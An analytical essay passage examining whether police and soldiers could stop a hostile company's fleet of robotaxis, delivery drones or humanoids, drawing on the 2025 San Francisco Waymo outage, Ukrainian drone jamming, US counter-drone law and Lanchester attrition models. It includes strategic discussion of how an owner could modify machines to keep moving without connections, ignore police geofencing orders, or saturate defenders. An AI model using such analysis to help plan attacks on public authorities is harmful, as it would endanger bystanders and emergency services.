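On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many Waymos stopped. The traffic lights, the mobile network and Waymo's remote staff all had problems that day, and the effects are easy to confuse. The episode therefore does not prove that robotaxis are helpless without a connection, although writers often cite it as proof.

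The first traffic lights failed around noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo's filing with California's utilities regulator (2026) adds that the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. The loss of the signals alone therefore did not stop the cars.

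But the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for a reply. Around 5 p.m. these requests rose well above normal and the replies slowed. Some cars stayed at junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. It had begun recalling some at 3 p.m. because its own facilities were losing power.

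Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars, according to its February letter to Senator Markey. That is roughly one for every 43 cars, which works only if few cars need help at once. If the staff can answer 100 requests a minute, they can keep up with 95, but at 110 the queue grows by ten every minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask for help will wait six minutes.

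It is less clear how much the loss of mobile service contributed. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that 5G failed and the cars lost contact with their base, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also reports that cellular networks failed. In an email quoted by LightSource, a Waymo spokesperson blamed delayed confirmations partly on the power cut's "impact on local connectivity". Waymo's post about the event and its later filing mention only the rush of requests.

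Overloaded staff are a better explanation for most of the delay than lost connections. Waymo says its cars try to pull over when they detect that they have lost their connection, so a car that waits in a junction for an answer is behaving as if it is still connected. However, a poor connection could have produced the same result for some cars by delaying messages without breaking the link.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., each lasting at least two minutes and recorded as needing outside help. A total of 829 cars had driven there, so some stopped more than once. The figure also includes stops caused by ordinary traffic. In over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The county transport authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. (Its statement that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled appears to confuse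 stops with cars.)

The stalled cars still delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA. The director of emergency management told a hearing in March that city staff had called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold (The Voice of San Francisco). The mayor finally reached Waymo through an executive.

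Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called this an "operational management failure" and said the cars' software did not seem to have failed (Fortune, 2025). The engineer Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants rules that force companies to have backup remote staff for a catastrophe, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, blamed the rules, telling CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service but regulators had required a connection.

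Waymo's response suggests that the cars could manage with less help. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment. After the power cut, it built a system that marks blacked-out areas so that the cars send fewer requests there. A hostile owner could stop the cars from sending requests at all. They would then make more mistakes at junctions but keep moving.

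The power cut is therefore good evidence for premise 4 only if the machines are unmodified. It also shows why police should be wary of jamming a fleet to stop it, since some cars might park but others might stop in front of a fire engine.

### How jamming changed drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine both armies jam on a scale that no city police force could match. In May 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and considered Russian jamming an important cause. In February 2025 they estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed, failed to reach their targets. That figure includes losses to technical faults, pilot errors and soldiers' gunfire as well as jamming.

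The jamming formula explains why the last part of an attack is the hardest. As the drone approaches the enemy, it moves farther from its pilot and closer to any jammer beside the target. It also descends, so hills and buildings block its radio link to the pilot, who can lose the video in the final seconds even if nobody is jamming the drone.

Russian forces responded by flying drones on fibre-optic cable, which they used in large numbers in the Kursk region from the second half of 2024. Ukraine soon did the same. The drone carries a spool of glass fibre that unwinds behind it as it flies. Video and commands travel along the fibre as light, so radio jammers can't interfere with them. By 2025 many spools held 10 to 20 km. A 10 km spool weighs about a kilogram, which would take up more than 40 per cent of the payload of Amazon's drone. The fibre can snag on trees, and in a city power lines and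 traffic could also damage it.

Automatic final guidance protects a drone against loss of its radio link only in the last part of the flight. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen. The drone's computer then tracks the target with the camera and keeps flying towards it, even if the link fails. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Her figures draw on interviews in Ukraine rather than a controlled trial, but they suggest that a modest amount of onboard autonomy can restore much of the effectiveness that drones lose to jamming.

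This evidence supports the sceptic on the simplest remotely piloted drones, since armies would not have accepted the weight and cost of fibre-optic cable if jamming did not work. It supports the sceptic much less on delivery drones and robotaxis, which already navigate by themselves. A robotaxi's owner would not need to add final guidance to get the car to the end of a street, and would mainly have to change what the car does when its radio link fails.

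### What else a jammer switches off

Soldiers at the front can jam almost every frequency that the enemy uses and accept the disruption to their own side. A city can't do this for long, because many police officers, ambulance crews and hospital staff rely on ordinary mobile networks, even where the emergency services also have a separate radio system. In the United States, the FirstNet service for emergency workers runs on AT&T's mobile network. It gives their calls priority over other customers', but priority does not help if jamming blocks the signal from the mast.

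Jamming satellite positioning does wider harm, because mobile networks use satellite signals to keep their masts synchronised and aircraft use them to navigate. In 2012 a driver who carried a small GPS jammer in his truck, apparently to hide his movements from his employer, disrupted a landing aid that Newark Airport was testing. In January 2022 a stray signal near Denver interfered with aircraft navigation for more than a day. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month in 2024 because GPS interference made the approach there unsafe. Airports often have other landing aids, but a government that jammed satellite signals over its capital would have to warn or divert aircraft.

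Switching off a mobile network avoids the stray noise of jamming but still cuts off the network's customers. Russia did this repeatedly in 2025 to keep Ukrainian drones from using mobile internet. The monitoring group Na Svyazi counted about 2,000 shutdowns across the country in July alone. People could not pay by card, order taxis or use online maps. Russia clearly thought the disruption was worth it, but it was facing long-range attack drones night after night.

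A government can also order mobile companies to disconnect only the fleet's SIM cards, so that everyone else's phones keep working. For a fleet that relies on public networks, this would be faster and do far less damage than jamming, provided the government knew which cards to block and the law let it act in time. An owner with a separate satellite network would be harder to cut off. Musk also runs SpaceX, whose Starlink satellites connect users directly to the internet, although each machine would need a suitable terminal.

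Any of these methods could also stop the government from using the fleet's links. Officers who seized a robotaxi company's operations centre might be able to order the cars to park, but the order would only reach cars that could still receive it. If the owner had already sent out hostile software, jamming could leave the cars following their last instructions, and nobody could recall them. Police would have to decide whether they were more likely to gain control of the company's computers or to stop the cars by cutting them off.

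The table shows which links each machine would need if its owner had changed how it responds to losing a connection. An unmodified machine would usually land, pull over or stop soon after losing its connection, even if it could move without one.

| Machine | To move | To be coordinated | To be useful to its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drone | Satellite positioning, unless cameras can replace it | Command link for any change of plan | Satellite positioning to reach the right place, and a video link to report what it sees |
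| Robotaxi | None within its mapped area | Mobile network for new destinations | None to block a road it has already reached, but remote assistance if it gets stuck |
| Humanoid working by itself | None | Wi-Fi or mobile network for new tasks | None for a task it already knows |
| Humanoid that a person controls | Continuous video and command link | The same link, plus contact between the operators | The same link, with very little delay |

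## What police and soldiers have and may use

A jammer is useful only if someone nearby has one, knows how to use it and has permission to switch it on. The officers who arrive first have the fewest tools, and hardly any American police officers have legal authority to jam or seize a drone. The sceptic overlooks these limits in the sixth step, that trained security forces would easily defeat the machines, by treating the state as a single force with every tool.

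### Who arrives, and with what

Patrol officers in a large American city usually reach an urgent call within minutes. They have pistols, often a rifle or shotgun in the car, and sometimes a spike strip. Two officers can push over a humanoid, and two patrol cars can box in a robotaxi that has stopped. But officers have almost nothing that works against a drone at 100 metres. In England and Wales, only about one officer in 25 carries a gun.

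Police tactical teams are much stronger on the ground. The Pentagon has given hundreds of American police departments surplus mine-resistant trucks, which weigh several times as much as a robotaxi. But most of these teams are part-time, and their members can take an hour to leave other duties and collect their equipment. A big-city force may have very little in the air. FedScoop's *Drones in Dallas* reports that the Dallas police had nine drones and five pilots during the 2026 football World Cup. These camera drones can follow an intruding drone but aren't built to bring it down.

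The armed forces have the jammers, interceptors and lasers, but keep most of them at bases, on the border or abroad. Even a base may lack protection. In December 2023 drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights, and nobody stopped them. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the military could not legally shoot them down unless they posed an imminent threat, and officials worried that jamming would disrupt emergency calls. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) mentions recent incursions over Fort McNair, an army post in Washington.

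The arrival times below are rough estimates for a large American city.

| Force | Arrival | Against drones | Against robotaxis and humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers | Minutes | Pistols, perhaps a shotgun | Patrol cars, spike strips, physical strength |
| Police tactical team | About an hour | Better rifles, rarely a jammer | Armoured trucks, rifles, bomb-disposal robots |
| Certified counter-drone team | Already there for a planned event, otherwise hours | Detection equipment, jammers, systems that take control of a drone | Nothing extra |
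| Military counter-drone unit | Hours to days | Jammers, interceptors, lasers, microwave weapons | Heavy weapons and many soldiers, if other units come too |

Very few American police officers have counter-drone training. The FBI's national school had trained 61 officers from 46 state and local agencies by 1 July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). That is about one in 13,000 of the country's nearly 800,000 state and local police officers. Rohlfing (2026), in *The Counter-UAS Certification Bottleneck*, counts more than 18,500 police and prison agencies that might want officers with this training, so about one agency in 400 had any.

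Those 46 agencies had an average of 1.3 trained officers each, but filling one post around the clock takes about five people. In FedScoop's *FBI counter-drone training isn't keeping pace with demand*, Charles Werner, who runs the non-profit DroneResponders, says that departments that had sent one person to the school needed cover for 16 hours a day during the World Cup but managed six, because that person had other duties. Tampa had one certified officer.

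The FBI expects to train another 250 officers to counter drones by the end of September 2027, and a military counter-drone task force now supplies some of the instructors (Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF-401 Partners with FBI to Expand C-UAS Training for Law Enforcement* (2026)). According to the policy site Legis1, the government projects that over the next two years about 1,500 agencies will be able to detect drones but only 150 will be able to stop them. In October 2026, 29 governors asked for more training places and for access for the National Guard, the part-time soldiers whom governors normally command (Walsh (2026), in *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*).

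Money is less scarce than trained people. A federal programme offers $500 million for counter-drone equipment, and Cal OES's *Notification of Subrecipient Allocation* (2026), an award letter in Los Angeles city files, grants $9.77 million for such projects. But Rohlfing explains that the federal money depends on the same certification, so a city can't avoid the wait for a place at the school by buying more jammers.

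### How American law controls counter-drone work

Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a crime. Jamming one can break communications law, and taking over its controls can break computer-crime law. In 2018 Congress exempted the Justice and Homeland Security departments from these laws when protecting certain sites. Local police had no such exemption until December 2025, when Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the annual defence bill.

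The Act left the details to an interim rule, in force since 1 July 2026. The rule separates detection from mitigation, the official word for disrupting, seizing or destroying a drone. The Congressional Research Service and the law firm Crowell & Moring, writing on Mondaq (2026), describe what a police force has to do before and after it stops a drone:

1. An officer passes an online course and test, which allows them to detect and track drones and to warn the people flying them.
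2. For mitigation, the officer also completes a two-week course in person at the FBI school in Huntsville, Alabama. An officer with only the online certificate may not stop a drone even in an emergency.
3. The force adopts a written policy and chooses equipment from federal lists. One list names approved types of technology, and the other names particular models that have passed a federal review. Until a type has approved models, trained officers may use any product of that type.
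4. The force gets permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to use any equipment that transmits radio signals.
5. The force notifies the FBI at least 30 days before an operation and submits a plan, signed by a senior official and checked by a lawyer, at least seven days before.
6. During the operation, an officer must judge that the drone is a credible threat and respond in proportion. The force tells air traffic control within five minutes of switching on its mitigation equipment.
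7. The force reports any mitigation within 48 hours.

An agency that knowingly skips the required coordination can face a fine of up to $100,000 per violation. The FCC has made radio approval easier for now by giving police a blanket permission that lasts 180 days, which would take it to about the end of 2026 (Holland & Knight, on Mondaq, 2026). CTIA, the mobile phone industry's trade body, has asked the FCC to reconsider its counter-drone decisions, arguing among other things that a ruling by the agency's bureaus departs from the commission's own interpretation of jamming (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions*, 2026). The police powers expire at the end of 2031 unless Congress renews them (FCC, 2026).

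The deadlines work for events scheduled months ahead, such as football matches, but police would not get 30 days' warning of an attack by a hostile fleet owner. Power stations, prisons and similar sites can get standing approval for up to a year, so a well-prepared city could protect a few fixed places continuously. The same plan would not let its officers follow a fleet to an unexpected target, so the city would need federal officers or a waiver.

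Many officers would presumably shoot at a drone that was attacking people, whether or not they held the required certificate, and prosecutors would be very unlikely to charge them. The rule has more effect on jammers, because a force can't improvise one during an attack.

Robotaxis and humanoids have much less legal protection than delivery drones. Police can use their ordinary powers to block or tow a car or to seize a robot. But the SAFER SKIES Act covers only aircraft, so it doesn't authorize local police to jam the radio links of a machine on the ground.

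### Britain and Germany

British law concentrates on the person flying the drone. Since 2021, a police officer who suspects an offence has been able to order that person to land it. Senior officers can also authorise interference with the drone's radio link. These powers help little if police can't find the pilot. In the best-known British case, reported drone sightings closed Gatwick Airport for about 33 hours in December 2018 and disrupted the journeys of some 140,000 passengers. The army brought in detection equipment, but police never identified a culprit. The local chief constable later admitted that some people might have seen police drones.

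In Germany, state police forces, the federal police and the army share the work of stopping drones. The federal police started a specialist counter-drone unit in December 2025 with about 60 officers, in a country of 84 million people. Neither Germany nor the United States has trained ordinary patrol officers to stop drones, so American rules alone don't explain the shortage of trained officers.

### What happened at the World Cup and in Baltimore

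The largest American counter-drone operation so far took place in summer 2026, when 11 US cities hosted World Cup matches. The government set up nearly 250 temporary no-fly zones (Department of Transportation, *Successful Counter-Drone Efforts Helped Keep Millions of Fans Safe*, 2026), and the FBI committed 5,000 agents (Putman, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*, 2026). Mike Torphy, who leads the FBI's counter-drone programme, told FedScoop that authorities detected nearly 1,700 unauthorised drones, seized 700 and took more than 400 mitigation actions.

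The tournament lasted 39 days, so these totals amount to about four detected drones per city per day. A delivery company with 75 launch sites could send more than that towards one building in a few minutes.

The pilots were also easy to find. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Federal agents target unauthorized drones flying over FIFA World Cup venues* reports that agents located them through the drones' Remote ID broadcasts. Officers then usually walked up to a surprised hobbyist and handed over a citation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the FBI's battle to keep drones out of World Cup sites* (2026). The FBI's director said his teams "took down" more than 700 drones, but there were only 400-odd mitigation actions, so the teams must have seized a few hundred drones without one.

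Near the stadium in Inglewood, agents did take control of several drones in flight and land them away from the crowd. This is safer than shooting, but the equipment has to be able to communicate with the drone, and it might not recognise a delivery company's private, encrypted link over the mobile network. At the Huntsville school, Lucas (2026, *FBI trains local and state police on how to stop growing threat*) saw an FBI drone that plays a siren and orders the pilot to land. A delivery drone's remote pilot could be in another city and would probably not hear it.

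The World Cup is therefore good evidence that police with months to prepare can protect a stadium from careless hobbyists, but weak evidence about whether they could stop someone determined to get a drone through.

In December 2025 the Secret Service, which protects the president, jammed and brought down a drone during the Army-Navy American football game in Baltimore, which President Trump attended (CBS News, *Secret Service's deputy head says drone swarms are a "huge problem"*). According to RedState's *Secret Service No. 2 Just Resigned As 'Friendly Fire' Drone Controversy* (2026), unnamed sources told RealClearPolitics that the drone belonged to the Secret Service itself and fell on or near a motorway. RedState is a partisan outlet and the claim is unconfirmed, but it is at least plausible because seven agencies were watching the same airspace that day (Vitka, 2025, *Federal officials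 declare M&T Bank Stadium a no-drone zone for Army-Navy Game*).

A similar mistake in Texas is better established. In early 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone belonging to Customs and Border Protection (The New Republic's *Airspace Shut Down After U.S. Government Shoots Its Own Drone*). The agencies said in a joint statement that the drone had seemed threatening. Over a city in revolt, defenders would have to distinguish the hostile fleet from police drones, television drones and perhaps another company's delivery drones.

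Matthew Quinn, then the Secret Service's deputy director, told CBS that he would love to call the problem of drone swarms solved, but "it's not." An agency that wants a bigger budget has a reason to stress such threats, but Quinn also had some reason to praise the technology, because he had worked for the maker of an interceptor that the Secret Service was adopting.

For a week in September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's laboratory let police try mitigation systems against several drones. *DHS Tests Counter-Drone Tech With State and Local Law Enforcement* (2026), which announced the tests, gives no success rates, but the programme normally publishes its results. These may be better evidence than most existing figures, which come from manufacturers or soldiers.

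### When police control runs through the company

Police can usually stop a robotaxi more easily by asking its owner to disable it remotely than by blocking its path. In San Mateo, south of San Francisco, Waymo disabled one of its cars and called the police, so officers had no need to chase it or shoot at its tyres.

California now requires this kind of help. Since July 2026, emergency officials have been able to send a robotaxi company a geofencing message marking an area on a map, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. Companies must also answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. During the 2025 power cut, San Francisco staff once spent 53 minutes on hold to Waymo.

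This should work well when a car drives into a fire scene by mistake. It takes time, and a car travelling at 25 km/h covers more than 800 metres in two minutes. But one message can clear a whole district, which would otherwise take dozens of officers.

If the company is the opponent, it can ignore the message, or acknowledge it and do nothing. The company also learns from it which streets the police want to clear, and therefore where they are about to operate. Officers would lose at least two minutes before they knew that the cars were not leaving. They might lose much longer if they blamed a technical fault, as they reasonably could after the power cut.

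Regulators' powers also depend on the company obeying. When California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, the cars left because the company complied. The FAA can withdraw a delivery company's permission to fly, but that does not bring down a drone already in the air. No comparable hotline or geofencing law appears to cover humanoids, so police would have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill from the start.

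The state could still put pressure on the company's employees. Most robotaxi staff did not take the job to fight the police, and a court order or the threat of prison might persuade some of them to park the fleet against the owner's wishes. This would work less well against a company that has automated most of the work of running its machines.

### Bystanders, falling drones and passengers

Police also hold back because a falling drone could hurt people below. A loaded Zipline P2 weighs 29 kg, so at a height of 100 metres it has about 28 kilojoules of potential energy. That is more than 800 times the 34 joules that the FAA's general rules allow for small drones flying over people. Air resistance would absorb some of the energy, and a parachute might slow the fall if it still worked.

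The drone would also keep moving forward as it fell. Ignoring air resistance, it would take 4.5 seconds to fall 100 metres, and at its cruising speed of 76 km/h it would travel about 95 metres forward in that time. An officer who disabled it over an empty square could drop it on a crowded street on the far side.

The officer has to weigh two possible mistakes, letting a hostile drone fly and bringing down a harmless one. Programming a robotaxi to decide when to stop involves a similar trade-off. In an invented example, a hostile drone would kill ten people, and a falling one has a one-in-five chance of killing someone in the crowd below. If the officer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the drone is hostile, letting it fly would cause 0.1 expected deaths and bringing it down would cause 0.2, so the officer should wait. If the chance is 50 per cent, the expected deaths from letting it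 fly rise to five, and the officer should act at once. Restraint therefore depends heavily on doubt about the owner's intentions, and would largely disappear after the first deliberate attack.

Devin Kowalski, a senior FBI official, told reporters that a drone dropping something harmless over a large event could cause a stampede, according to DefenseScoop. Shooting down a drone over a crowd could also cause one. Jamming avoids bullets but can disturb passing aircraft, so five government departments agreed on 9 November 2026 to coordinate their counter-drone tests with the FAA and FCC. The FAA has also assessed the safety of the military's laser and can close airspace around such weapons (MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety*).

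The main restraint on using force against robotaxis is the risk to people inside. Police can ram an empty car or crush it against a wall, but at night, or through tinted glass, they may not know whether it is empty. A 2022 US Justice Department policy forbids federal officers to shoot at a moving vehicle just to disable it. They may fire if the vehicle threatens someone's life and there is no other reasonable defence, such as stepping aside. If a hostile owner kept ordinary passengers in some of the cars, police would hesitate to use force against any car in the fleet.

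In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers to save people on the ground. The court saw no such objection if the plane carried only attackers or was empty. By the same reasoning, shooting at a drone or an empty robotaxi is much easier to justify legally than shooting at a hijacked vehicle with innocent passengers inside.

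Humanoid robots are the least difficult of the three to use force against. Police need strong justification to shoot a person but not to destroy a machine, so their main concern is hitting someone behind the robot.

### Soldiers at home

Most democracies restrict the use of soldiers against their own residents. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send them to suppress a rebellion or to enforce federal law when the ordinary courts cannot. Governors can also call out their own National Guard.

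Germany's constitution sets a more specific test. The army may help fight "organised armed insurgents" if the police cannot cope and the democratic order is in imminent danger. Lawyers could dispute whether a fleet of unarmed taxis meets that description. Either chamber of parliament can order the army to stop. In Britain, a civil authority asks for military help and a defence minister approves it.

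A defender of the sceptical argument can reply that none of this would matter in an open revolt, because no president would wait for the FBI to certify more police officers while a company's machines were attacking a ministry. Much of the necessary authority also already exists. The SAFER SKIES Act widened the powers of federal officers, who can now act against drones wherever necessary to protect the public. The July rule took effect before any public consultation, so the government could presumably relax it just as fast.

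Courts would probably be too slow to stop a troop deployment. Troops went to Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests against immigration raids, and a federal judge ruled almost three months later that their use had broken the Posse Comitatus Act.

The reply is right about the law, at least once everyone agrees a revolt is under way, but soldiers take time to arrive. After a bomb killed 22 people in Manchester in May 2017, nearly 1,000 British soldiers were guarding important sites within two days, under an existing plan. During the Los Angeles riots of 1992, the first National Guard troops reached the streets about a day after the violence began, partly because their ammunition was late, and federal troops followed two days after that.

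Troops can be slow to arrive even when they are based nearby. On 6 January 2021 the head of the US Capitol's police urgently asked for the National Guard shortly before 2 p.m., while a crowd was breaking through his lines. The Guard's armoury is about two miles away, but the troops arrived after 5 p.m., mainly because of delays in getting approval from the Pentagon. Officials would have much less reason to hurry if robotaxis were parked outside a ministry than they had that day, when the crowd was plainly violent and live on television.

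Soldiers would therefore probably decide a siege that lasted for days, but might arrive too late for a seizure that ended by evening. Those who arrived would easily overpower humanoids and clear robotaxis off the streets with armoured vehicles. Drones would be harder to stop, because most infantry units do not specialise in countering them. Federal counter-drone resources are too small for the threat, according to the interim rule, as reported in ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule on How Local Law Enforcement Can Take* (2026). A president could within an hour authorise every police officer in the country to jam drones, but nearly all of them would still have no jammer.

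## Large numbers of weak machines against few defenders

A shortage of equipped officers matters little when one drone strays over a stadium, but it could matter a great deal if 2,000 machines arrived at once. The sceptic assumes that a thousand weak machines are about as easy to beat as one, but that depends on how much harm each machine can do to the defenders and how quickly they can deal with it.

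### Lanchester's two laws

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published simple equations for how two forces wear each other down. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, writes them for a red and a green army, and his letters also suit robots and guards:

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

R is the number of robots still working at time t, and G is the number of guards still fighting. The left-hand sides are the rates at which those numbers change. Each guard disables g robots per minute, and each robot disables r guards per minute.

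These equations imply that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle, a result called the square law. The robots win if this quantity is positive, the guards win if it is negative, and the sides are equal if it is zero. Doubling the number of robots doubles the harm they do each minute and halves each robot's share of the guards' fire, so their combined strength quadruples. Making each robot twice as effective would only double it.

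Suppose there are 100 guards, each 16 times as effective as one robot. Matching them would take 400 robots, because 400² = 16 × 100² = 160,000. With 500, the robots would win and have 300 left.

Under Lanchester's linear law, a side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, which are not squared. Parity then requires rR = gG, so the owner would need 16 × 100 = 1,600 robots. The difference between the number of robots needed under the linear law and under the square law grows as the machines get weaker.

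| Each guard's effectiveness compared with one robot's | Robots needed against 100 guards, square law | Robots needed against 100 guards, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 200 | 400 |
| 16 times | 400 | 1,600 |
| 100 times | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 times | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The square law applies when every fighter can aim at any opponent, as with rifles on open ground. The linear law applies to hand-to-hand fighting, where extra fighters have to wait their turn, and to both sides firing blindly into an area. MacKay adds a case that resembles police facing a crowd of robots, in which a few very effective fighters face a huge number of weak ones. The effective fighters find targets easily while the weak ones get in each other's way, so the early part of the battle can follow the linear law even though both sides aim.

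Machines converted to carry guns might come close to the square law. Humanoids that have to grab an officer, or cars that have to hit one, would fit the linear law better, because only a few can get through a doorway or along a street at a time.

Even under the square law, numbers help only if the machines arrive together. If the 400 robots came in four groups of 100, and the guards beat each group before the next arrived, about 87 guards would be left at the end. A fleet scattered across a city would tend to arrive in separate groups unless somebody coordinated it.

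Neither law predicts real battles well. MacKay reports that analysts who fitted more flexible versions to past battles got very different results from one battle to the next. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) also notes that the basic model describes two isolated forces without reinforcements. The laws are more useful for finding which assumptions decide the outcome.

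### Machines that inflict no losses

For an unmodified machine that stops for people, r is zero, so the robots' strength is zero under both laws, whether there are 400 of them or 4 million. The guards lose nobody, and the number of robots falls steadily until none are left. The sceptic is therefore right that no number of unmodified machines can win by attrition.

This conclusion, however, holds only if r is exactly zero. Suppose 2,000 machines face 50 police teams, a ratio of 40 to one. Under the square law, a machine needs only 1/1,600 of a team's effectiveness for parity. If a team disables one machine every three minutes, each machine would have to disable one team every 80 hours of fighting. The linear law is more realistic for machines without guns and sets a much higher threshold, 1/40 of a team's effectiveness, though a robotaxi reprogrammed to run people down might still reach it.

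Machines that can't hurt anyone can still use up the defenders' time, attention and ammunition. This is partly why Russia sends decoy drones, which usually have no warhead, alongside its attack drones.

### How long a fleet keeps defenders busy

If the machines never disable a team, the time needed to clear them all is

T = Nt/B

The time needed to deal with all the machines is T = Nt/B, where N is the number of machines, t is the time one team spends on each, and B is the number of teams. With 2,000 machines, 3 minutes each and 50 trained teams, T is 120 minutes, during which the teams could do nothing else.

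Fifty teams is a generous assumption for drones, since the FBI's school had trained only 61 officers nationwide by July 2026. Three minutes might be enough to push over a humanoid and tie it up, but not to tow a robotaxi.

A long clearing time matters only if the machines are heading somewhere. The teams can stop at most BW/t machines in a period W. Adding machines only gives the defenders more work until the fleet reaches this saturation point, after which every extra machine gets through. If all 2,000 machines could reach their destinations within 30 minutes, the teams could stop 500, and the other 1,500 would arrive unopposed.

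Attempts to stop a machine can also fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the defenders make n independent attempts on every machine, the share that gets through is

L = (1 − p)ⁿ

With two attempts, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, L is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, which is 180 of the 2,000 machines. A third attempt would cut the number to 54.

The attempts may not be independent, though. Fog that hides a drone from the first team may also hide it from the second. In the worst case, the second attempt would fail whenever the first did, and 600 machines would get through.

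The clearing formula leaves out many factors, including reinforcements, terrain and weapons that stop many machines at once. Each row below changes one assumption in the example.

| Change | Time to clear the machines |
|---|---|
| None | 2 hours |
| 30 per cent of the machines need a second attempt | 2 hours 36 minutes |
| Teams travel for 5 minutes between machines | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 50 more teams arrive after an hour | 1 hour 30 minutes |
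| The owner sends 10 more machines every minute | 5 hours |
| Each attempt stops 10 machines at once | 12 minutes |

If the owner could send more than about 17 machines a minute, the teams would not finish until the supply ran out. But sending even 10 a minute for five hours would take another 3,000 machines.

Defenders can do better than the formula predicts by ignoring machines that don't matter. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) assumes that a defence with few weapons and delays between shots can't protect everything, so it has to choose which drones to stop based on their likely damage and what they are heading for. If only 200 of the 2,000 machines threatened anything important, the 50 teams could clear those in 12 minutes. They would first have to identify those 200, which is hard when the machines look identical.

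*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) simulated drones defending a site against other drones. The defenders stopped 99.9 per cent of the attackers over 5,000 runs without sensing uncertainty, and 85.6 per cent over another 5,000 runs with it. Uncertain sensing raised the share of attackers getting through from one in 1,000 to about one in seven, with the same ratio of attackers to defenders.

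The range of the defenders' weapons can matter just as much. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) modelled two opposing swarms and found that when the defenders' weapons fell short of a critical range, the attacking swarm performed as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. The result applies only to that scenario, but officers with shotguns could face something similar if drones stayed above their range.

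Such models give planners little help deciding how many defenders to buy. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) varied the number of defenders from 1 to 70 against 50 attackers and found that the number needed to protect a valuable target depended on the model of losses used. These studies also concern drones that can destroy something, so they apply more to converted machines than to a fleet carrying parcels.

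### Mass drone attacks in 2026

Russia's attacks on Ukraine provide the largest current record of drones arriving in large numbers. The figures below count drones that the Ukrainian military says it shot down or disrupted electronically, and the military has an interest in reporting a high success rate. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) gives the monthly total, UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down* gives the weekly total, and UA.News' *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down* (2026) gives the total for a single night.

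| Period in 2026 | Drones launched | Stopped | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 6,473 | 75% | 66% | 89% |
| 22–28 November | over 1,900 | about 83% | 77% | 91% |
| Night of 28–29 November | 140 | 72% | 59% | 98% |

The rows aren't fully comparable because the October total covers only Shahed-type attack drones, while the November figures include decoys. The air force also published its count for 28–29 November while the attack was still going on, so the final rate may have been higher.

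Speed seems to have mattered more than numbers, at least within this range. In all three periods, Ukraine stopped a much larger share of the slower, propeller-driven drones than of the jet drones, and the smallest attack had the lowest overall interception rate. The intensity of an attack still affects the result, as do the weather and a shortage of missiles, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*.

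A defence like Ukraine's would probably stop most delivery drones too, if it could track them. But Ukraine combines fighter aircraft, missile batteries, mobile gun teams, interceptor drones and jammers, and has had years of practice. No American or European police force has anything similar.

Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 shows how warning time can help defenders. Iran launched about 170 drones along with its missiles, and Israel said none of the drones reached its territory. The drones needed hours to get there, and Israeli, American, British and Jordanian aircraft were waiting for them. A delivery drone flying from a depot in the same city as its target would arrive in minutes.

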